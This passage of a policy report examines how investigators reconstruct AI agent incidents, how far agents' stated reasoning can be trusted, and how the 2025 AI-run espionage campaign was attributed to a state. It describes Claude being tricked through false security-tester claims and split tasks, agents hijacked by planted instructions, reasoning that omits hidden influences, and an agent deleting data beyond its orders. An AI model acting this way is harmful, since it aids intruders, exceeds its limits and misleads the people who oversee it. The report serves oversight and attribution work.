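Classification makes this evidence harder to share. A log that quotes a secret convoy schedule is itself secret, so the model's developer may have no one cleared to read it. Thirty experts who met in Valencia in March 2026 described a similar conflict in civilian systems, where the records needed for accountability can expose confidential data (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*). One of their suggestions is selective disclosure, in which each reviewer receives only the relevant parts. In a military case, though, the withheld part may contain the cause, such as a wrong date in the schedule.

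An armed force could avoid sending logs outside by running an open-weight model on its own network. In a second test, Canale and Soulis had five models watch runs as they happened, with one chance to correct an action. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, did about as well as the best of them. GPT-6.1 Sol came last, although it had been among the better models at explaining the same failures afterwards. A model that is useful for investigating incidents may therefore be poor at monitoring agents live.

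Conditions outside the agent also change before an inquiry begins. The depot will have sent its batteries elsewhere, and an enemy may have removed a planted line from the contractor's catalogue. Investigators therefore need the exact text the agent read, kept in a log that the agent could not alter.

Model updates can also make a failure disappear. Canale and Soulis tried to collect new failures from a stronger agent, Qwen 3.8 Flash. In 210 attempts at 70 tasks, it produced only three failures that tended to recur, and even those runs succeeded at least 60% of the time when replayed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had produced 21 usable failures on 20 of the same tasks. If a supplier has replaced the model since an incident, a successful replay may show only that the new version is better. Armed forces can prevent this by keeping a copy of an open-weight model, or by requiring the supplier to preserve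 each version for as long as an inquiry might need it.

### Stated reasoning as evidence

Some logs include the agents' written reasoning, which METR's investigators used to infer why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. This text can greatly help in finding errors. When Xu and Gao removed it from one set of logs, the accuracy of three models fell by 42 to 46 percentage points, from just under 60%. But those errors were injected, and text that helps locate an error may not accurately explain why the agent made it.

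In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic put hints in test questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Still, if an agent doesn't mention an influence, that is weak evidence that the influence was absent. For example, a supply agent could choose the wrong depot because of a line of planted text and write only that the depot was closest.

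False reasoning in a log can also mislead the model that reads it. Xu and Gao filled the gap with text that had played no part in the agent's choices, and this badly misled the models trained on the benchmark's labels, while two general-purpose models lost at most nine points. An intruder who controlled an agent might be able to hide an error in a similar way from an investigator's specially trained tool.

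Investigators who have the model's weights can also look at its internal activity. Naagarajan and Streif measured how far this activity departed from the pattern in successful runs. Given one failed run and one successful run, their measure ranked the failed one as more suspicious 79% of the time, compared with 55% for a similar measure based on the text. The measure can help investigators pick out runs for review, but it does not explain what happened in them.

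Investigators can most safely use an agent's stated reasoning as a list of claims to test. If the agent wrote that it had checked the part number, the tool log should contain that check. If it wrote that it chose a depot because that depot was closest, the investigator can change the distances in its input to make another depot closest, then sample the decision 20 times. If the agent still chooses the original depot 18 times, distance was probably not the reason. If removing a line from the contractor's catalogue changes the choice in most samples, that line was probably the reason for the original choice.

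## The 2025 espionage campaign run with AI agents: tracing an attack to a state

An army investigating its own agents can read their logs, but when the agents work for an attacker, the best logs may belong to the company that supplies the model. In September 2025, Anthropic, which supplies Claude, noticed that someone was using the model to break into other organisations' networks. That November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002.

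The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. They also split the work into tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work.

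Human operators chose the targets and approved the move from finding a weakness to exploiting it, the use of stolen credentials, and the final choice of data to take. In its announcement, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign. The operators also had to check Claude's results, because these included credentials that didn't work and public information presented as important discoveries.

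The company makes three separate claims: an AI agent carried out most of the campaign, a particular group directed the agent, and a state backed that group.

### Did an agent do the work?

Anthropic has the best evidence for this claim because it holds the requests that the attackers sent to Claude. At the peak, the requests came several times a second, too fast for anyone to type. But this rate shows only that the work was automated. The attackers' own software tracked progress and moved the operation from one phase to the next, so some of the autonomy came from ordinary code.

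The 80–90% figure also depends on what one counts. In one of Anthropic's two examples of how the work was divided, Claude worked for 1–4 hours and a person for 2–10 minutes. In the other, Claude worked for 2–6 hours and a person for 5–20 minutes. Comparing the low figures with each other and the high figures with each other puts the human share of the total time at only about 3–5%. But people made most of the decisions that a court or a foreign government would care about.

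Critics mostly disputed how autonomously the AI had acted. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports suspicions that Anthropic had played down the human role, perhaps as marketing. In The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), James Corera of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute accepted that hackers could now hand over large parts of their work to AI, but said "human orchestration still anchors key elements". The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its announcement's claim of thousands of requests per second.

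Some accounts of the attack went further than Anthropic's. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026), written at the US Army's cyber institute, calls the attack "fully automated", but the human approvals contradict this. The Congressional Research Service told Congress that the group had targeted the code behind Claude. Anthropic later published no such finding, and its witness at a congressional hearing had already testified that the attackers did not compromise that code.

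The basic claim has since become easier to believe. In June 2026, researchers at the security company Hunt.io found a different campaign by examining 13 servers in Hong Kong, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). Logs on the servers showed the operators using Claude Code and a DeepSeek model to rework exploits and plan ways around defences.

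### Who directed it?

Anthropic's November report gives almost no evidence for the group's identity. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, supplied some when he testified before Congress in December. The transcript, House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), gives three reasons for blaming China: the attackers hid behind a sophisticated network of relays, their targets matched known Chinese interests, and they kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays.

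Working hours alone are weak evidence, since Taiwan, Singapore and Western Australia share China's time zone. Holidays narrow the list of possible locations. However, Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September, within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and banned the accounts over the next ten days. China had no public holiday between early June and 1 October that year, so the holiday pattern must come from activity outside those weeks, perhaps earlier use of the same accounts. Graham did not explain this.

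The relay network could be much stronger evidence if investigators had seen the same machines in earlier Chinese operations, but Graham did not say whether they had. Anthropic shared technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies, so some outsiders may have been able to check its conclusion, but the public could not. The pieces of evidence are also less independent than they look, because an intelligence service that wanted to frame China would both imitate the working hours and choose suitable targets.

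Anthropic supported a later attribution better. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) links another group to Midnight Blizzard, hackers whom Western agencies have tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Anthropic compares the group's behaviour with other investigators' public findings, including Microsoft's July account of the same attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. It also published indicators that security teams can look for in their own networks (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*).

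Investigators used to treat a skilled, large-scale operation as a sign of a state, but Anthropic now considers sophistication an unreliable sign because AI lets small groups work at that level. One espionage operation in the 2026 report involved two undergraduates in Changsha. They and their colleagues targeted about 50 organisations and collected material that matched Chinese state priorities. A government might have directed them, or they might have hoped to sell to one. One of them was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

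### Was the state behind it?

"State-sponsored" can describe an intelligence officer, a paid contractor or a hacker whom the authorities merely tolerate. We can't tell which of these the attackers were from their lunch breaks, because employees of a private company take them too. In 2025 Anthropic said with "high confidence" that the campaign was state-sponsored, but in its 2026 report it called the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". That may be only a change of wording, since the company did not retract anything.

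China rejected the accusation. Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said he was not familiar with the report but criticised "accusations made without evidence" and said China opposed hacking. In March 2026, responding to press reports that the Pentagon was discussing AI tools to probe China's power grids, a ministry spokeswoman called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026).

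A government would probably deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty, so the denial is little help in determining who was responsible. But Lin's objection about the evidence was fair, because the company had not yet published its grounds when he spoke.

American politicians nevertheless treated the attribution as settled. At the December hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner said the Chinese government had "just launched the first-ever AI-powered cyber attack against our country", but Graham's written testimony describes the targets as foreign governments and global companies. Magaziner used the attack to argue against selling advanced chips to China. Graham also argued for keeping such chips from China, a position Anthropic had held for some time. Anthropic's position doesn't make its attribution wrong, but it is a reason to want evidence that others can check.

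### The law of state responsibility

The main rules are in articles that the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments accept much of their content as customary law. GCSP's *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025) applies the articles to hacking.

A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army and intelligence services, even when they exceed their authority or disobey orders while acting in an official capacity. It is also responsible for the conduct of private bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority. It is responsible for what other private people do only if they act on its instructions or under its direction or control.

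Lawyers disagree about how much control a state must have over a group to be responsible for what it does. In a 1986 case about Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice required "effective control" of the particular operation, so American money, training and weapons did not make the United States responsible for everything the Contra rebels did. In 1999 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a looser test of "overall control" to organised armed groups. The International Court rejected that test for state responsibility in 2007, but some lawyers still want something like it for hackers, because a victim can rarely prove who directed each intrusion.

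Whether the GTG-1002 campaign was legally China's act depends largely on who gave the four to six approvals. If intelligence officers did, it was China's act under any of these tests. If a contractor gave them and a ministry had supplied the list of targets, the list could count as instructions. If the ministry only bought whatever the contractor stole, the case would probably fail the effective control test. Anthropic has published nothing that would show which of these happened.

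Even a proven link to the state would not show that China broke international law, which has no general ban on peacetime spying. France maintains that a state can violate another's sovereignty by penetrating its computer systems. Britain has said that no separate rule of this kind exists for cyberspace.

### When an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose an army tells an agent to map a foreign network without changing anything, and the agent deletes a database. The state would be responsible under either of two legal views. Many lawyers would treat the agent as equipment that soldiers deployed, so the deletion would be the state's act, much like damage from a missile that flew off course. Others would treat a highly autonomous system as if it were an organ of the state, and a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their orders.

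The harder disagreement is over intent. Yazdinejad and colleagues argue that sovereignty, attribution and states' duty of care depend on identifiable human intent, which an agent's response may lack. This probably overstates the problem for an army's own agent, because the 2001 articles do not make intent a general condition of responsibility. A particular rule may still require it, and lawyers dispute, for example, whether an accident can be a use of force. The argument is stronger when a power company's agent cuts off a neighbouring country's grid, because no state organ was involved.

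Acts by a contractor's agent are also difficult to attribute to a state. According to the commission's commentary, a state that instructs private people is not usually responsible for acts that clearly go beyond those instructions, unless it had effective control of the operation. Unlike a human hacker, an agent might delete a database without anyone having decided to delete it. The agent's permissions would then be useful evidence. A ministry that approved an agent with permission to delete files can hardly call a deletion unforeseeable, but it has a better case if it allowed the agent only to read files and the agent bypassed that limit.

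According to Just Security, international law arguably also requires states to take care that AI agents developed or deployed on their territory don't cause harm through malfunction or misuse. This duty would matter when nobody can prove that a state directed an attack. If governments accepted it, it would apply to suppliers' home countries too. GTG-1002's victims could ask what China had done to stop the hackers and what the United States had done to stop the misuse of an American model.

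### A radar link closes during a border dispute

A state has a different problem when its own agent causes the harm. In an invented case, two neighbouring countries, Arland and Belmark, dispute their border. Arland's army uses an agent to defend the network at an air base. A civilian radar station sends its data through that network to controllers in Belmark. At 02:14 the agent closes the link, and Belmark loses its radar picture along 80 kilometres of border. This looks to Belmark's generals like the first step of an air attack.

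The agent may have malfunctioned by mistaking a radar software update for an intrusion. An administrator at the base may have misused it. Or a foreign service may have hijacked it with a stolen key or through prompt injection.

| Evidence | Malfunction | Insider's misuse | Foreign hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to the agent | Standing orders only | A new order from an administrator's account | None, or an order from a stolen account |
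| Text the agent read | The update and normal alerts | Nothing unusual | A planted instruction, unless the attacker used a stolen key |
| Source of the "close" command | The agent's own server | The agent's server | The agent's server, or an outside machine with its key |
| Replay of the decision | The agent often closes the link again | It does so only with the administrator's order | It does so only with the planted text |
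| Evidence outside the agent | Earlier false alarms after updates | Door records place the administrator at the terminal | Other victims find the same text or machines |

No single row of the table is enough to identify who was responsible. Misuse of a stolen administrator account looks like an insider's work until the door records show that the account's owner was at home. An insider could also plant text in Belmark's language to make the incident look foreign. Even if the replay shows that planted text caused the closure, Arland still doesn't know who wrote the text.

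By 04:00 Arland's investigators have found no suspicious order, and they put the chances at 70% for a malfunction and 30% for a hijacking. Then they find a planted instruction in the agent's input, written in Belmark's language. A hijacking by this route would always leave such text. But hostile services scatter it widely, so it also turns up on 10% of ordinary nights. The chance of a hijacking rises to:

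0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) ≈ 81%

At 05:00 a minister accuses Belmark on television of sabotaging the radar link to create a pretext for war. Belmark's government knows the accusation is false. It concludes that Arland is inventing an excuse for an attack that has already begun, and launches its aircraft.

At noon the investigators finish replaying the incident with the planted text removed, and the agent still closes the link in 18 of 20 runs. If that result is 20 times as likely after a malfunction as after a hijacking, the chance of a hijacking falls to about 18%. The planted text was there all along but probably had no effect. The minister's statement was reasonable on the evidence at 05:00, but it was probably wrong, and by noon the aircraft are already in the air.

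If Arland had announced a malfunction at 03:00 and the replay had then pointed to a hijacking, Belmark would have suspected that the first explanation was a lie. Arland would do better to reopen the link at once and tell Belmark by hotline only what it knows: its agent closed the link at 02:14, the link is working again, and the cause is not yet clear. Once it had checked, it could add that no officer ordered the closure.

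Which state is legally responsible also depends on the cause. Arland is probably responsible if its army's agent malfunctioned or if a soldier misused official access, even against orders. If a foreign state hijacked the agent, that state is responsible for the closure, though Belmark might still complain that Arland guarded the agent carelessly. If Belmark takes countermeasures before it has established the cause and targets the wrong state, it may itself be responsible for an unlawful act.

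### Evidence in the supplier's hands

If Arland's agent runs on a commercial model in its supplier's cloud, the supplier may have records that neither government has, such as logs of another customer spending three weeks testing the same planted sentence on the same model. In 2025, each of GTG-1002's victims could examine only its own network, while Anthropic could see activity against about 30 targets and connect the accounts behind it.

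Anthropic acknowledged that, as the supplier, it could see only the use of Claude. On a closed military network, a supplier may see nothing, so the army must keep the records itself.

An account's name can also mislead. Anthropic found that attackers steal customers' access keys partly because the activity then appears to come from the keys' owners. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If the planted sentence had come from an account belonging to a dental firm in Belmark, Arland might have taken this as confirmation that Belmark was guilty. Anthropic also accuses the Chinese companies Moonshot and DeepSeek of silently passing their own customers' requests to Claude, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. In such cases, Anthropic's records might identify the reseller but not the real user.

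If the supplier is foreign, Arland may have to ask another government for help. Formal requests for evidence often take months, and this crisis could become a war within hours. The supplier's government may side with Belmark or be a suspect itself. It could delay the records or release only the parts that suit it, and Belmark would have similar doubts about records from Arland's ally. A contract guaranteeing emergency access would reduce the delay, but a foreign government could still block the transfer.

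An attacker can run an open-weight model on private machines and rehearse the hijacking without any supplier noticing. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns that more sophisticated attackers may choose these models to avoid monitoring. Investigators then depend on other traces, such as the logs that Hunt.io found on the attackers' servers. But if Arland's own agent ran on an open-weight model, investigators could start the replay at 04:00 without waiting for a foreign company to agree.
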